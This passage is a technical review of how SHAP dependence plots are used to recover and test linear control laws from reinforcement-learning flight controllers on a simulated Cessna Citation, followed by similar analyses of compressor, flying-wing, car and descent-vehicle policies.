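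To compare the segments, van Zijl drew combined dependence plots. Each panel overlays one input's dependence plots from all the segments in different colours. The panels share a vertical scale, so the most influential inputs stand out. If the controller's response to an input stays the same throughout the flight, the coloured lines in its panel are parallel.

All the lines were straight. For the elevator, the lines for the pitch rate and its error were also nearly parallel, while the slopes for the angle of attack and the pitch angle varied more. Van Zijl attributes the straight lines to the small network and the simple task, and the small size of the commands supports this. The elevator stayed within about 1.25 degrees of trim, while its limits are −20.05 and 14.90 degrees. In such a small part of its range, the slope of the output tanh changes by less than 1 per cent. The lack of biases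 also helps, because reversing the sign of every input then reverses the command. This rules out quadratic terms, so the first departure from a straight line is cubic.

Because the actor has no biases, van Zijl dropped the constant and kept only the slopes. Averaged over all the steps in the selected segments, the elevator law is

$$\delta_e = -0.408\,q - 0.137\,\alpha + 0.054\,\theta + 0.746\,e$$

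Here $\delta_e$ is the deflection from trim, $\alpha$ is the angle of attack, $\theta$ is the pitch angle, and $e = q - q_{ref}$. In a climb with $q = 1$, $\alpha = 5$, $\theta = 8$ and $e = 0.1$, the four terms are −0.41, −0.69, +0.43 and +0.07, which add up to a command of −0.59 degrees.

A positive elevator deflection pushes the nose down, so the gain on the error is stabilising. The gain on the pitch rate has the opposite effect. Van Zijl explains this by the aircraft's natural damping, which resists any pitching motion. The elevator must stay deflected to maintain a pitch rate, even when the error is zero. The pitch-rate gain does the same job as the feedforward term in the PX4 autopilot.

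Despite the destabilising gain, the controller still opposes the unwanted pitch rate from a gust, because its response is the sum of the two gains, −0.408 + 0.746 = 0.338.

The other two laws have these gains, in degrees of deflection per degree or per degree per second:

| Input | Aileron | Rudder |
|---|---|---|
| Roll rate $p$ | −0.219 | −0.067 |
| Yaw rate $r$ | 0.055 | 0.003 |
| Sideslip $\beta$ | −0.026 | −0.007 |
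| Roll angle $\varphi$ | 0.003 | −0.023 |
| Roll-rate error, $p - p_{ref}$ | 0.665 | 0.050 |
| Sideslip error, $\beta - \beta_{ref}$ | 0.003 | −0.001 |

The aileron law has the same structure as the elevator law. It strongly opposes the error and adds a command that sustains the roll against the wings' damping. Its tiny gain on the roll angle is misleading because the slope was positive in some segments and negative in others, so the values nearly cancel in the average.

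The rudder law is more surprising because it barely responds to sideslip, even though the rudder's main task is to keep sideslip at zero. It relies instead on the roll rate and the roll angle, which Van Zijl concludes are more effective at cancelling sideslip. The response to the roll rate offsets adverse yaw, the tendency of the wings to turn the nose away from the direction of the roll. The response to the roll angle probably keeps turns coordinated. This worked well on a flight with very little sideslip, but the law would barely correct sideslip from another source. The two sideslip gains add up to −0.008, so a gust that caused 5 degrees of sideslip would move the rudder by only 0.04 degrees until the other inputs changed or the controller learned to respond.

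### How closely the laws match the network

Van Zijl compared each actual command with three reconstructions computed on the recorded states: the output of the actor with frozen weights, the sum of the SHAP values and the base value, and the output of the linear law fitted to that segment. In the plots, the three reconstructions coincided and differed visibly only from the actual command, so the visible differences came from freezing the weights, not from SHAP or the linear fit. The thesis gives no error figures for this agreement.

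The test with 640 short segments showed that SHAP didn't need long segments to get enough background data. With about 20 background states per segment, the SHAP values still reproduced the frozen actor. Van Zijl credits the way DeepSHAP calculates gradients, but the actor's near-linearity is enough to explain the result, because the slopes of a linear law don't depend on the background data. For a more nonlinear actor, 20 states could be too few.

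The short segments also followed the actual elevator command more closely over the whole flight, although a close-up shows local mismatches. Van Zijl concludes that very short segments fit poorly in places. The mismatches may also occur because these segments include the periods of rapid learning that the four-second minimum had excluded.

### Flying the recovered laws

A law that matches recorded commands can still fail when its own commands determine the next state. Van Zijl therefore removed both networks and flew the same mission using the three linear laws, with their gains fixed at the averages given above.

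The aircraft remained stable and completed the mission. The aileron commands and roll rate were almost the same as with the learning controller. Sideslip was slightly larger but stayed within 0.2 degrees. The elevator law did worse, leaving a clearly visible gap between the pitch rate and its reference that was absent with the learning controller.

Van Zijl suspects that the elevator controller has to adapt to changes in airspeed. To check, van Zijl divides the flight into two-second pieces and plots the gains over time. The gains on the pitch rate and its error changed little, while those on the angle of attack and the pitch angle changed more. But the airspeed lagged behind the gain on the angle of attack, which van Zijl notes counts against airspeed as the cause.

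The size of the change also counts against it. The airspeed stayed between about 77 and 82 metres per second, and a conventional gain schedule based on the square of the airspeed would change a gain by about 13 per cent over that range. But the gain on the angle of attack varied by about as much as its average.

A more likely explanation, which van Zijl doesn't test, is that learning in flight acts as an integral term. The recovered elevator law has no term for accumulated error. If level flight at a new speed needs 0.25 degrees more elevator than the law supplies at zero error, the gain of 0.746 can supply it only if an error of about 0.34 degrees per second persists. This is the steady-state error of proportional control, and the outer loop can still hold the correct altitude by shifting the reference.

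The learning controller can remove this error by changing its weights. Leaving aside the critic's contribution, each update to a linear actor changes the gain on an input in proportion to the error multiplied by that input. The angle of attack stayed near 5 degrees during the flight, so its gain accumulated past errors, and the gain multiplied by the angle acted as an adjustable constant. A change of 0.05 in the gain shifts the command by 0.25 degrees. The gain on the error itself hardly moved because the error was small. At an error of 0.1 degrees per second, each update to that gain is a fiftieth of the update to the gain on the angle of attack.

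If this explanation is right, the drifting gains on the angle of attack and pitch angle mostly correct the trim, and an engineer could replace them with a fixed law plus an integral term. Flying that law on the same mission would be a simple test.

### Side effects of the segment method

The gains over time also show where the method divides the flight unnecessarily. Two neighbouring segments of the elevator controller had different weights but the same gains, because different sets of weights can produce the same response. Van Zijl recommends merging such segments after the SHAP analysis.

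For the ailerons and rudder, the method also places a segment border when any weight changes, even one that affects only the other surface. Checking only the weights that affect the command under study would increase the coverage. A gain is hard to estimate when its input barely changes within a segment. For this reason, the plotted rudder gain on the roll angle jumped to zero just before 50 seconds, although nothing suggests that the controller's behaviour changed.

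### A damaged aileron

In another simulation of the same mission, van Zijl weakened the ailerons after 67 seconds. The captions describe them as 25 per cent less effective, but according to the text the simulation multiplied the aileron command by 0.25, a loss of 75 per cent. The SHAP values for the aileron command spread over roughly four times their earlier range, which fits the larger loss better, because the controller would then have to command four times the deflection for the same effect.

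The roll rate followed its reference closely again after about 50 seconds. The combined dependence plots show how the controller achieved this. The lines for the roll rate, its error and the roll angle became much steeper after the damage, while the elevator's lines stayed nearly the same.

The rudder's lines also became steeper, even though the rudder was undamaged. Sideslip peaked at around 0.5 degrees, compared with about 0.1 degrees in the undamaged flight. Van Zijl suspects the shared hidden layer is the cause. The aileron and rudder commands come from the same ten neurons, so when learning strengthens the connections into those neurons to get more aileron, it also strengthens the rudder's response. Van Zijl proposes using a separate network for each surface but doesn't test this. For an engineer, this side effect of learning is the most useful finding, because it showed up in the plots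 and someone watching only the roll rate would have missed it.

Sample coverage for the aileron and rudder controller rose from 68 to 81 per cent in this flight, although the controller had to adapt far more. The threshold is a fraction of the range of the weights, and the damage widened that range, so the threshold allowed larger changes. To compare two flights, an analyst should use the same absolute threshold for both.

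### Evidence from one simulator

The closed-loop flight supports only the claim that, for two small networks making gentle corrections, the slopes of SHAP plots give linear laws that can fly the mission they came from. Van Zijl did not test the laws on a different mission, so the flight does not show how well they generalise. The simulation also assumed perfect measurements. Retraining from different random weights might divide the gains differently between correlated inputs, such as pitch rate and pitch angle.

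Van Zijl calls for tests on harder tasks and other learning algorithms, and for experiments in which control engineers judge whether the explanations help them. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen have since applied SHAP to the same type of controller at high angles of attack and large sideslip angles, again in simulation. Constant weight segment detection appears to have no published use outside van Zijl's thesis.

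*Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of a related learning controller on a real aircraft in the CS-25 class, the European certification category for large aeroplanes. This controller also combines reinforcement learning with a local linear model that it identifies in flight. Recordings from such flights would include the sensor noise and disturbances that van Zijl's simulation left out.

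## Testing whether the recovered law reproduces the policy

A recovered law can pass an open-loop test and fail a closed-loop test, or the reverse. The open-loop test checks whether the law returns the same command as the policy for the same state. The closed-loop test runs the law in place of the policy and checks whether the machine stays on the same path.

### An open-loop test

1. Set aside several whole flights before fitting anything. Splitting the data by time step doesn't work, because at 50 steps a second every held-out state has a nearly identical neighbour in the fitting data.
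2. Recover the law from the remaining flights. Write down its gains, its constant and the actuator limit, and decide how large an error is acceptable.
3. Run the law and the actor on the recorded states of the held-out flights. The recording supplies each next state, so a bad command has no consequences.
4. Calculate the error in the actuator's own units, such as degrees of elevator. Report the mean error, the root-mean-square error and the largest error.
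5. Plot the residual, which is the actor's command minus the law's, against time and against each input.

Reporting the error in actuator units lets readers judge whether it matters, because they can convert it into a tracking error, which they can't do with a percentage of explained variance. For example, if the gain on the tracking error is 0.75, a constant command error of 0.1 degrees takes a lasting tracking error of 0.13 degrees per second to cancel.

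If the controller keeps learning, the total error has two parts:

$$u_{actual} - u_{law} = (u_{actual} - u_{frozen}) + (u_{frozen} - u_{law})$$

Here $u_{frozen}$ is the output of the actor with the fixed weights used for the SHAP analysis. The first bracket is the effect of weight changes, and the second is the formula's error. Plotting the frozen actor's output with the law's output and the actual command, as van Zijl did, shows the two effects separately.

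The residuals often suggest what is wrong with a law:

| Pattern in the residual | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Missing or wrong constant | Add the base value and the intercepts again |
| Straight slope against one input | Wrong gain | Look for a scaling error or an omitted correlated input |
| Bend against one input | Actuator limit or other nonlinearity | Fit the two sides of the bend separately |
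| Slope that changes with a second input | Scheduled gain | Fit the law in bands of the second input |
| Error that grows away from the middle of a segment | Changing weights | Compare with the frozen actor |
| Oscillation at twice the frequency of the manoeuvre | Oscillating gain or curved response | Shorten the segments and inspect the dependence plots |

### A closed-loop test

In a closed-loop test, the law replaces the actor in the simulator, as in van Zijl's flight with the recovered laws. The starting state, time step, actuator limits and outer loops stay the same. The engineer then tests both controllers with the same gusts, sudden reference changes and sensor noise, and at a different airspeed or loading. If the original controller learns in flight, it is fairer to compare the law with the frozen actor, because a fixed law cannot adapt.

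Actuator effort and the amount of delay the loop tolerates are worth measuring along with tracking error. Adding delay one time step at a time until the loop becomes unstable shows how much it tolerates. Two controllers with the same gains should fail at about the same delay, so this test can reveal differences between controllers whose tracking looked identical.

The disturbances matter because a controller that tracks well keeps its error small, so a recording made without them shows little about how the controller responds to a large error.

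### Why neither test is enough

Take an aircraft whose pitch rate follows

$$\dot q = -1.6\,q - 4u$$

and an actor with the law $u = -0.4q + 0.75e$, where $e$ is the measured pitch rate minus the reference and a positive $u$ pushes the nose down. Substituting the law gives $\dot q = -3e$. With a fixed reference, an error of 1 degree per second shrinks to 0.05 within a second.

Now suppose the only recording is of a slow, smooth manoeuvre. The standard deviation is 2 degrees per second for the pitch rate and 0.05 for the error, and the two are uncorrelated. An engineer drops the error term because its SHAP values are small, leaving $u = -0.4q$. In the open-loop test, the root-mean-square error is less than 0.04 degrees, and the law explains 99.8 per cent of the variance in the commands. In the closed loop, the pitch-rate term exactly cancels the aircraft's natural damping, so $\dot q = 0$.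 The aircraft does not respond to the reference, and if a gust adds 1 degree per second to the pitch rate, the law never corrects the change.

The opposite can happen if the recovered law has twice the correct gain on the error, $u = -0.4q + 1.5e$. When a gust raises the pitch rate from 0 to 1 with the reference at zero, the actor commands 0.35 degrees and the law commands 1.1, so an open-loop test on a recording with gusts would reject the law. In the closed loop, the law removes the error in half the time. It would therefore score higher than the actor on a test that measured only tracking, even though it is a different control law and tolerates less delay.

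The closed-loop test is even easier to pass when the aircraft is stable. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen found that a simple proportional-plus-derivative controller on the pitch rate recovered from a stall in much the same way as their learning controller. They think the aircraft's natural stability probably caused the recovery. Passing the same stall test would therefore be very weak evidence that a recovered law matches the actor.

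### Three manoeuvres outside the linear range

The straight lines in van Zijl's plots might have come from gentle flying, where an aircraft responds almost linearly. To test this, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen put the same type of learning controller into harder conditions on the simulated Cessna Citation. In two manoeuvres, it followed a pitch-rate reference just above the stall speed, which was about 55 m/s at the test altitude of 2,000 metres. The simulated wing stalls at an angle of attack of 10 to 11 degrees. In the third manoeuvre, the controller followed a roll-rate reference while holding a sideslip of 13 degrees.

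All three references were sine waves with an amplitude of 5 degrees per second.

| Manoeuvre | Airspeed | Weight drift | Recovered law compared with the recorded commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch rate, 0.2 Hz | 58 m/s | 7.8% | Elevator: similar shape, wrong values |
| Pitch rate, 0.05 Hz | 56 m/s | 7.2% | Elevator: missed an oscillation at twice the frequency |
| Roll rate, 0.2 Hz, 13° sideslip | 90 m/s | 1.9% | Ailerons and rudder: close match |

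The sideslip was 14 degrees. Trimming the aircraft at that angle takes 21.89 degrees of rudder, slightly more than the limit of 21.77, and the controller never reduced the sideslip error.

Training took 500 to 1,000 seconds of simulated flight, compared with about 60 seconds in ordinary conditions. It failed about half the time on the slow pitch manoeuvre. During the faster pitch manoeuvre, the aircraft stalled and recovered more than once. The analysis left out the last 25 seconds, when the controller diverged.

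The researchers chose one segment from each run in which the actor's weights hardly changed. They measured drift as the difference between a weight's largest and smallest values, divided by the largest absolute value of any weight in the segment, and allowed up to 10 per cent. A small weight can therefore change by a large fraction of its own value and stay within the limit. In the plot of the faster pitch manoeuvre, the weights reach about 4 in absolute value, so a drift of 7.8 per cent is a change of about 0.3, which is enough to reverse the sign of a weight of 0.2.

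De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen froze the actor at the middle of each segment and ran DeepSHAP with 200 random background states. The dependence plots were nearly straight in all three manoeuvres, even in the segment with stalls. For the elevator, the slopes were positive for the pitch rate and the angle of attack and negative for the pitch angle and the reference. They interpret the reference term as starting a manoeuvre and the pitch-rate term as damping it.

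### Why the plots were so straight

They considered four explanations for the straight lines. The learning algorithm might be able to learn only linear laws, but they thought this very unlikely for a network with nonlinear neurons. Separating the pitch controller from the roll and yaw controller might have forced linear laws, but each manoeuvre involved only one of the two. The manoeuvres might have been too gentle, but the aircraft was already stalling or close to its rudder limit. They preferred the fourth explanation, that the controller learns fast enough to keep adjusting a linear law, so it doesn't need a nonlinear one.

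The paper does not discuss whether DeepSHAP itself made the lines straighter. In the faster pitch manoeuvre, the SHAP values of the reference run from about −40 to 40 degrees, although the paper's actor can move the elevator by at most 20.05 degrees from trim. These values are possible because DeepSHAP runs the network only on complete recorded states. In those states the pitch rate follows the reference, and the large contributions of the two partly cancel.

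A small example shows the effect. Let the actor be

$$u = 20 \tanh\!\big(0.4\,(q - q_{ref})\big)$$

with $q = 5$ and $q_{ref} = 4.5$, and let both be zero in the background. The command is 3.9 degrees.

| Method | SHAP value of $q$ | SHAP value of $q_{ref}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact marginal values | 21.1 | −17.1 |
| DeepSHAP | 39.5 | −35.5 |

Dividing the values of $q$ by 5 gives a slope of 4.2 for the exact calculation and 7.9 for DeepSHAP. The actor's true local gain is 7.7. DeepSHAP is closer because the exact calculation also includes states where the pitch rate is 5 and the reference is zero, which put the tanh almost at its limit. The DeepSHAP slope is therefore the better estimate of the gain in ordinary flight, but a linear law based on it omits the limit. If a gust pushed the pitch rate 3 degrees per second above the reference, a linear law with a gain of 8 would command 24 degrees,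 while the actor would command only 16.7.

The missing limit may also have affected the open-loop test of the elevator law. The plot comparing the law with the recorded commands extends to −60 degrees, far beyond what the actor's limit allows. The extreme values must therefore come from the linear law, and applying the same limit to the law would have removed them.

### The open-loop result

To rebuild each controller, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen fitted a straight line to each dependence plot, kept the slopes and set the constant to zero. They then ran the resulting laws on the recorded states and compared the commands. They considered repeating the simulations with the laws in control but decided that comparing commands at identical states would be more direct.

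That is a reasonable way to check whether two formulas agree, but it does not show whether the laws could fly the aircraft. This matters even for the ailerons and rudder, where the match was close. The yaw rate was slowly growing during the sideslip manoeuvre, and the reward did not penalise it, so the law, the actor or both could have failed in a longer closed-loop run.

The researchers tested the laws on the same segments used to fit them, and they plot the results without reporting numerical errors. The lack of held-out data weakens the evidence for the aileron and rudder laws. It matters little for the elevator law, which fails even on the data used to fit it, so unfamiliar states can't explain the failure.

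De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen attributed the mismatch to the changing weights. To check, they divided the segment from the faster manoeuvre into ten equal parts and repeated the analysis on each. The match improved, and the slopes differed between parts, especially for the angle of attack and the pitch angle. During stall recovery, some of the plots were slightly curved at strongly negative pitch rates and at angles of attack above 12.5 degrees. They considered a straight line good enough for every input except the pitch rate.

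For the slower manoeuvre, they divided one 20-second cycle into six parts, with 150 background states in each. The slopes again changed gradually, most for the pitch angle, and none of the plots were curved. The six laws reproduced the faster oscillation better than the single law had, but were somewhat less accurate overall.

They describe the result as a linear law with continuously changing slopes, like an extreme form of gain scheduling. However, a gain schedule gives the same gains whenever the aircraft returns to the same condition, while a learning controller's gains also depend on what it has learned. Judging from the axes of the plots, the gain on the pitch rate was around five times as large in the faster manoeuvre as in the slower one, although the airspeeds were similar, at 58 and 56 m/s. A schedule based on the square of the airspeed would change the gain by 7 per cent.

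Six sets of gains describe those 20 seconds of flight but don't predict the next 20. To test whether the gains follow a real schedule, an engineer could fit them as functions of airspeed and angle of attack on half of the segments and predict the gains in the other half.

In the thesis version of the study, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen report similar near-linear laws for nonlinear reference signals and for flight at the limits of the control surfaces. They also apply SHAP to a controller trained offline with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, and that controller's laws are nonlinear. If such a controller stops learning before the flight, its weights stay fixed during the test, so a linear law that fails the open-loop test must have the wrong form or the wrong coefficients.

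### Changing weights or a missing constant

The zero constant could also have caused some of the elevator error, though de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen do not examine this. Dropping the constant is safe only if the actor's response stays linear down to zero inputs. Near the stall, the angle of attack was around 9 degrees and the pitch angle varied around a positive value, so a curved response between the origin and those states would make zero the wrong constant.

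The two explanations predict different errors. If the weights change over time, so do the gains, and the error varies with time and with the inputs. Dropping the constant shifts every command in a segment by the same amount and cannot add or remove an oscillation.

The missing oscillation in the slower manoeuvre therefore points to the weights. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen mention that some weights varied slightly and periodically in this run. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this could double the frequency. Let the gain on the pitch angle contain a part $K_1 \sin \omega t$, and let the pitch angle contain a part $A \sin \omega t$. The command then contains

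$$K_1 A \sin^2 \omega t = \tfrac{1}{2} K_1 A\,(1 - \cos 2\omega t)$$

which oscillates at twice the frequency of the manoeuvre. A pitch rate with an amplitude of 5 degrees per second at 0.05 Hz swings the pitch angle by about 16 degrees in each direction. If the gain varies by only 0.1, the extra oscillation has an amplitude of 0.8 degrees of elevator. At 0.2 Hz the pitch angle swings by only 4 degrees, and the same variation in gain adds 0.2 degrees. A curved response could double the frequency too, but the dependence plots for this manoeuvre were straight.

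The evidence from the faster manoeuvre is less clear. The law's output had the right shape but the wrong values, which looks like the effect of a missing constant, yet the law fitted well during the stall recoveries. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen suggest that the weights at those times were close to the frozen ones. But an aircraft's nose drops as it recovers from a stall, bringing the pitch angle closer to zero, where a law forced through the origin should also fit better. The high angle of attack during the stall should make such a law fit worse, so the good fit during the recoveries doesn't show whether the error came from a missing constant or from changing weights.

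The improvement after splitting the data is better evidence that the weights change. Shorter segments bring the frozen weights closer to the real ones, but they don't correct for a missing constant. The loss of overall accuracy in the slower manoeuvre could come from the constants, since each of the six laws would need its own constant and the researchers apparently set them all to zero.

The close match for the ailerons and rudder is consistent with both explanations. That run had the least weight drift, and its weights stayed below about 0.6. Small weights keep the neurons in the nearly linear part of their range, so the constant should be small too.

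Changing weights probably caused most of the elevator error, though the constant contributed an unknown amount. Separating the two would take little work, because the base values and intercepts already give the constant for each segment and the engineer can add it back to the law. Running the frozen actor on the recorded states would then show how much error remains when the weights are fixed.

### The constant sideslip reference

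The sideslip reference stayed at 13 degrees throughout the roll manoeuvre, and all its SHAP values were zero. An input that never varies has a SHAP value of zero whatever its weight, so these zeros don't support De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen's conclusion that the controller holds the sideslip without relying on the reference.

The controller may have relied on the reference. The network had no biases, and a constant input of 13 adds a fixed amount to each hidden neuron, as a bias would. Ordinary gradient steps can also change the weights on this input, which they could not do if the reference were zero.

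A direct check is to run the frozen actor twice on the same recorded state, once with the reference at 13 degrees and once at 12. Any difference in the rudder command would show that the actor responds to the reference. A closed-loop test could then change the reference in flight. The recovered law has no gain on the reference, so it would not respond to the change, whether or not the actor does.

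The measured sideslip has a milder form of the same problem. It stayed between about 12.98 and 13.02 degrees, so its SHAP values were tiny, and de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen infer that it barely affects the ailerons. For the rudder, the gains read roughly from the axes are 0.01 on the sideslip and 0.006 on the roll rate. The sideslip's gain is at least as large as the roll rate's, even though its SHAP values are more than a hundred times smaller.

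### The sign of the pitch-rate gain

The elevator's gain on the pitch rate was positive near the stall but negative in van Zijl's training segment. Both studies examined the same controller, but their different choices of inputs may explain the opposite signs. Van Zijl used the pitch rate and the tracking error, while the near-stall plots use the pitch rate and the reference.

The one command that van Zijl breaks down in detail, at 57.24 seconds, allows a rough conversion. The pitch rate was 1.65 degrees per second at that moment. If the pitch rate and the error both average about zero, dividing their SHAP values by the inputs gives gains of −0.29 and 0.96. In terms of the pitch rate and the reference, this is

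$$-0.29\,q + 0.96\,(q - q_{ref}) = 0.67\,q - 0.96\,q_{ref}$$

These are the signs found near the stall. The estimate for the error is uncertain because the error was so small, but the law averaged over van Zijl's mission has the same signs, with gains of +0.338 on the pitch rate and −0.746 on the reference.

The conversion leaves the other gains unchanged, so it can't explain why the gain on the pitch angle was positive in van Zijl's training segment and negative near the stall. The gain on the angle of attack also had opposite signs in the mission law and near the stall. The different flight conditions may be responsible, or the controller may have used these slowly varying inputs mainly to correct the trim, in which case the signs of their gains would be weak evidence about damping.

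The paper is also unclear about which inputs the near-stall actor received. The text lists the tracking error, but the plots and the formula for the law use the reference. The plotted values run from about −5 to 5 degrees per second, which is the range of the reference signal. A tracking error that large in the slower manoeuvre would mean the controller was hardly tracking, so the plots probably show the reference. The network may have received the reference directly, or the researchers may have converted the inputs for the analysis.

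Anyone who rebuilds the law first has to establish whether the second gain multiplies the reference pitch rate or the error. With the converted gains of 0.67 and −0.96, a pitch rate of 3 and an error of 0.1, the reference is 2.9 and the correct command is −0.77 degrees. Using the error in place of the reference gives +1.91 degrees, which pushes the nose the wrong way. An open-loop test on a few seconds of recorded flight would catch the mistake.

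## What SHAP has shown in other control tasks

Apart from the two Cessna studies, few studies have used SHAP to write down a control law and compare it with the controller. Most rank the inputs by importance, as the robotic lever study did for three decisions of a robot arm. A few also plot how the command changes with each input. These plots are more useful for recovering a law than a ranking is, because an engineer can fit a line to them and test the result.

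### Air compressors in a tool factory

The most thoroughly examined recent example is the compressor controller of Bezold and colleagues, from December 2025. It was designed for a factory with one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors, each rated at 30 kW, and about 5 cubic metres of air storage. The researchers recorded two weeks of operation at 5-second intervals and used the measurements to set up a simulator. They trained the policy in the simulator with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

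The policy receives the pressure, one to five demand forecasts and the current load of each of the three compressors, for a total of five to nine inputs. In a simulation of one representative day of recorded demand, it kept the pressure lower than the installed controller did and used about 4 per cent less energy.

For the SHAP analysis, the researchers drew 1,024 random background states and 120 random states to explain. They don't name the SHAP algorithm they used. The plots include the nearly straight lines for pressure and forecast described earlier. The researchers also broke down the command in nine cases, combining low, normal and high pressure with forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 per cent. Low pressure and high forecasts raised the total command, while high pressure and low forecasts lowered it. Any law with a negative gain on pressure and a positive gain on the forecast would give this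 pattern, so the nine cases are consistent with the lines but are weak evidence for them.

The reward formula printed in the paper doesn't explain the policy's response to low pressure. It subtracts the cost of electricity, a penalty for pressure above the reference and a penalty for excessive switching, all of which are smallest when the compressors are off. The policy still learned to produce more air at low pressure, so the training must have discouraged low pressure in some way that the formula omits.

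The SHAP values for the fixed-speed compressor's load tended to be negative when the compressor was off. Bezold and colleagues find this counterintuitive and tentatively suggest that at low demand even the compressor's minimum output would be too much. The switching penalty could also explain it, since a policy that has learned to avoid frequent starts should command less air from a compressor that is off. Training a second policy without the penalty would show which explanation is right.

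The researchers checked the SHAP ranking against the average gradient over 800 random states and against the forecast sweeps. All three methods use the same network, so their broad agreement makes a faulty SHAP calculation unlikely. This comparison does not test a control law, because the researchers never combined the slopes into a formula.

The paper also analyses a policy after only five training iterations. SHAP ranked the load of one compressor as the policy's most important input, ahead of the pressure and the forecast. The paper calls this ranking incorrect and concludes that attributions mean little until a policy performs reasonably well. But the barely trained network may have responded most to that load. If so, SHAP described a bad policy correctly, which is useful to an engineer looking for faults.

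### The compressor policy over time

Bezold and colleagues also plotted SHAP values over time, once varying demand with pressure fixed, and once varying pressure with demand fixed. They call these closed-loop trajectories, but in a real air system higher demand lowers the pressure, so fixing one while the other changes breaks the loop. Changing only one input does make a gain easier to read from the plots.

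In the pressure sweep, the SHAP value of the pressure stayed positive, although the scatter plots show negative values at high pressure. The sweep may have stayed below the background average. The pressure's contribution grew mainly while the pressure was rising or falling, but a policy without memory cannot distinguish rising pressure from steady pressure at the same value.

The paper describes this policy as Markovian, meaning its command depends only on the current inputs, but the policy may have a memory because its network contains a long short-term memory unit, which carries information from one step to the next. SHAP must hold that memory at some value while it varies the inputs, and the paper doesn't give that value. If the software cleared the memory before each evaluation, the SHAP values describe the first step after a restart.

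### A flying wing with delayed inputs

*Explainable deep reinforcement learning for three-axis robust attitude control* (Yue, Huo et al., *Aerospace Science and Technology*, November 2026) applies KernelSHAP to a harder flight-control problem, controlling the attitude of a flying wing. The aircraft has no tail and turns its nose with drag rudders, surfaces that slow one side of the aircraft, so motion about one axis disturbs the others.

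The researchers used PPO to train separate networks for pitch, roll and yaw, one after another. The inputs include coupling states, which help each network counteract the effects of the other axes, and time-lagged states, which help it compensate for actuator delay. They plotted the SHAP values over time and used flight dynamics to interpret them. In simulation, the controllers tracked their commands through severe turbulence and large changes in the aircraft's parameters. The simulations did not test the interpretation of the SHAP values.

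Time-lagged inputs make such plots easy to misread. As an invented example, take a controller with a gain of 0.5 on the pitch rate $q$, running at 50 steps a second, that compensates for a delay of 0.1 seconds by extrapolating:

$$u_t = 0.5\left(q_t + 0.1\,\frac{q_t - q_{t-1}}{0.02}\right) = 3q_t - 2.5q_{t-1}$$

In a steady pull-up at 2 degrees per second, with background averages of zero, the SHAP values are +6 for the current pitch rate and −5 for the previous one. The command is only 1. On a time plot, the two inputs seem to be fighting each other. With the current pitch rate and its latest change as inputs, the same law is

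$$u_t = 0.5q_t + 2.5(q_t - q_{t-1})$$

The SHAP values are then 1 and 0, and the law is recognisable as proportional-plus-derivative control. These inputs also avoid the impossible states that SHAP creates when it pairs current and previous pitch rates from different moments.

### RL-SHAP diagrams for a car

Liessner and colleagues had already plotted contributions along a trajectory in 2021. They trained their car controller with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the actor-critic method described earlier. Its seven inputs are the speed, the previous acceleration, the current speed limit, and the values and distances of the next two limits, up to 150 metres ahead. The reward penalises slow driving, energy use, jerk and speeding.

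After training, the researchers recorded the car on a new route. They avoided random test inputs because these could contain combinations of values that never occurred in training. They then calculated SHAP values with an explainer based on DeepLIFT, the method that DeepSHAP extends.

An RL-SHAP diagram plots each input as a curve along the route, coloured red where the input raises the command, blue where it lowers it, and grey where it has little effect. Low speeds raised the command and high speeds lowered it. The curve for the distance to the next speed limit turned blue about 300 metres along the route, as the car approached a lower limit. Once the car had started accelerating, the previous acceleration tended to keep it accelerating, which Liessner and colleagues attribute to the jerk penalty.

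The diagram shows the sign of each effect clearly but not its size, because the colour scale runs only from −1 to 1, the range of the command. At 270 metres, the current speed limit of 33.3 m/s contributed 1.45, which must have the same colour as a contribution of 1. The previous acceleration added 0.09, and the four inputs describing future limits added 0.16 in total. Together with the base value and the contribution of the speed itself, these brought the command to 1, full acceleration.

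The curves for the second upcoming speed limit were mostly grey, and Liessner and colleagues conclude that it seems less important to the controller. The route could not show this because it never had two changes of limit within 150 metres, so the distance to the second one stayed at 150 metres throughout. They also built the explainer from the states of the same run, so the SHAP values of this constant input had to be zero. A route with two limits close together would show whether the second one matters to the controller.

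They checked the other findings against expert knowledge. For example, a controller that accelerated harder at very high speed would be suspect. This check can reveal that a gain has the wrong sign, but not that it has the wrong size. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related chart for a machine-control task, with coloured curves showing how the importance of each input changes during an episode. The SHAP values used in an RL-SHAP diagram are enough to draw a dependence plot for each input, and the slopes of those plots would have given a first estimate of the car's gains.

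### An emergency descent from 30 kilometres

*Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI* (Raz, Nolan and colleagues, 2022) studies an unpowered passenger vehicle that starts at 3 km/s and has to descend from 30 to 3 kilometres as quickly as possible. Once a second, a PPO policy chooses one of 11 angles of attack between −20 and 20 degrees. Its inputs are time, altitude, velocity and flight path angle (the angle between the vehicle's path and the horizontal).

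A policy whose command stays constant and then jumps has no gain in the ordinary sense. A law recovered from it would be a switching rule, such as one that raises the nose below a certain altitude.

Raz and colleagues used KernelSHAP because they believed that the library's methods for neural networks did not support reinforcement learning. But an actor is an ordinary neural network, and both Cessna studies used DeepSHAP on their actors. Raz and colleagues took their data from 1,000 simulated descents, which contained about 39,000 states in total. They used 999 descents as background data and explained the states from the remaining one. Altitude had the largest SHAP values overall, followed by velocity, but velocity ranked first at some points in the descent.

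The paper lists the SHAP values just before and after three changes in the angle of attack. The last column below is the sum of the four unrounded values.

| Angle of attack | Time | Altitude | Velocity | Flight path angle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8° | 0.34 | 1.28 | 3.67 | 0.28 | 5.58 |
| −10° | 0.16 | 1.87 | 3.45 | 0.10 | 5.58 |
| −10° | 0.16 | 3.35 | 1.92 | 0.15 | 5.58 |
| 0° | 0.15 | 3.84 | 1.42 | 0.17 | 5.58 |
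| 0° | 0.13 | 5.21 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 5.58 |
| 20° | 0.11 | 5.37 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 5.58 |

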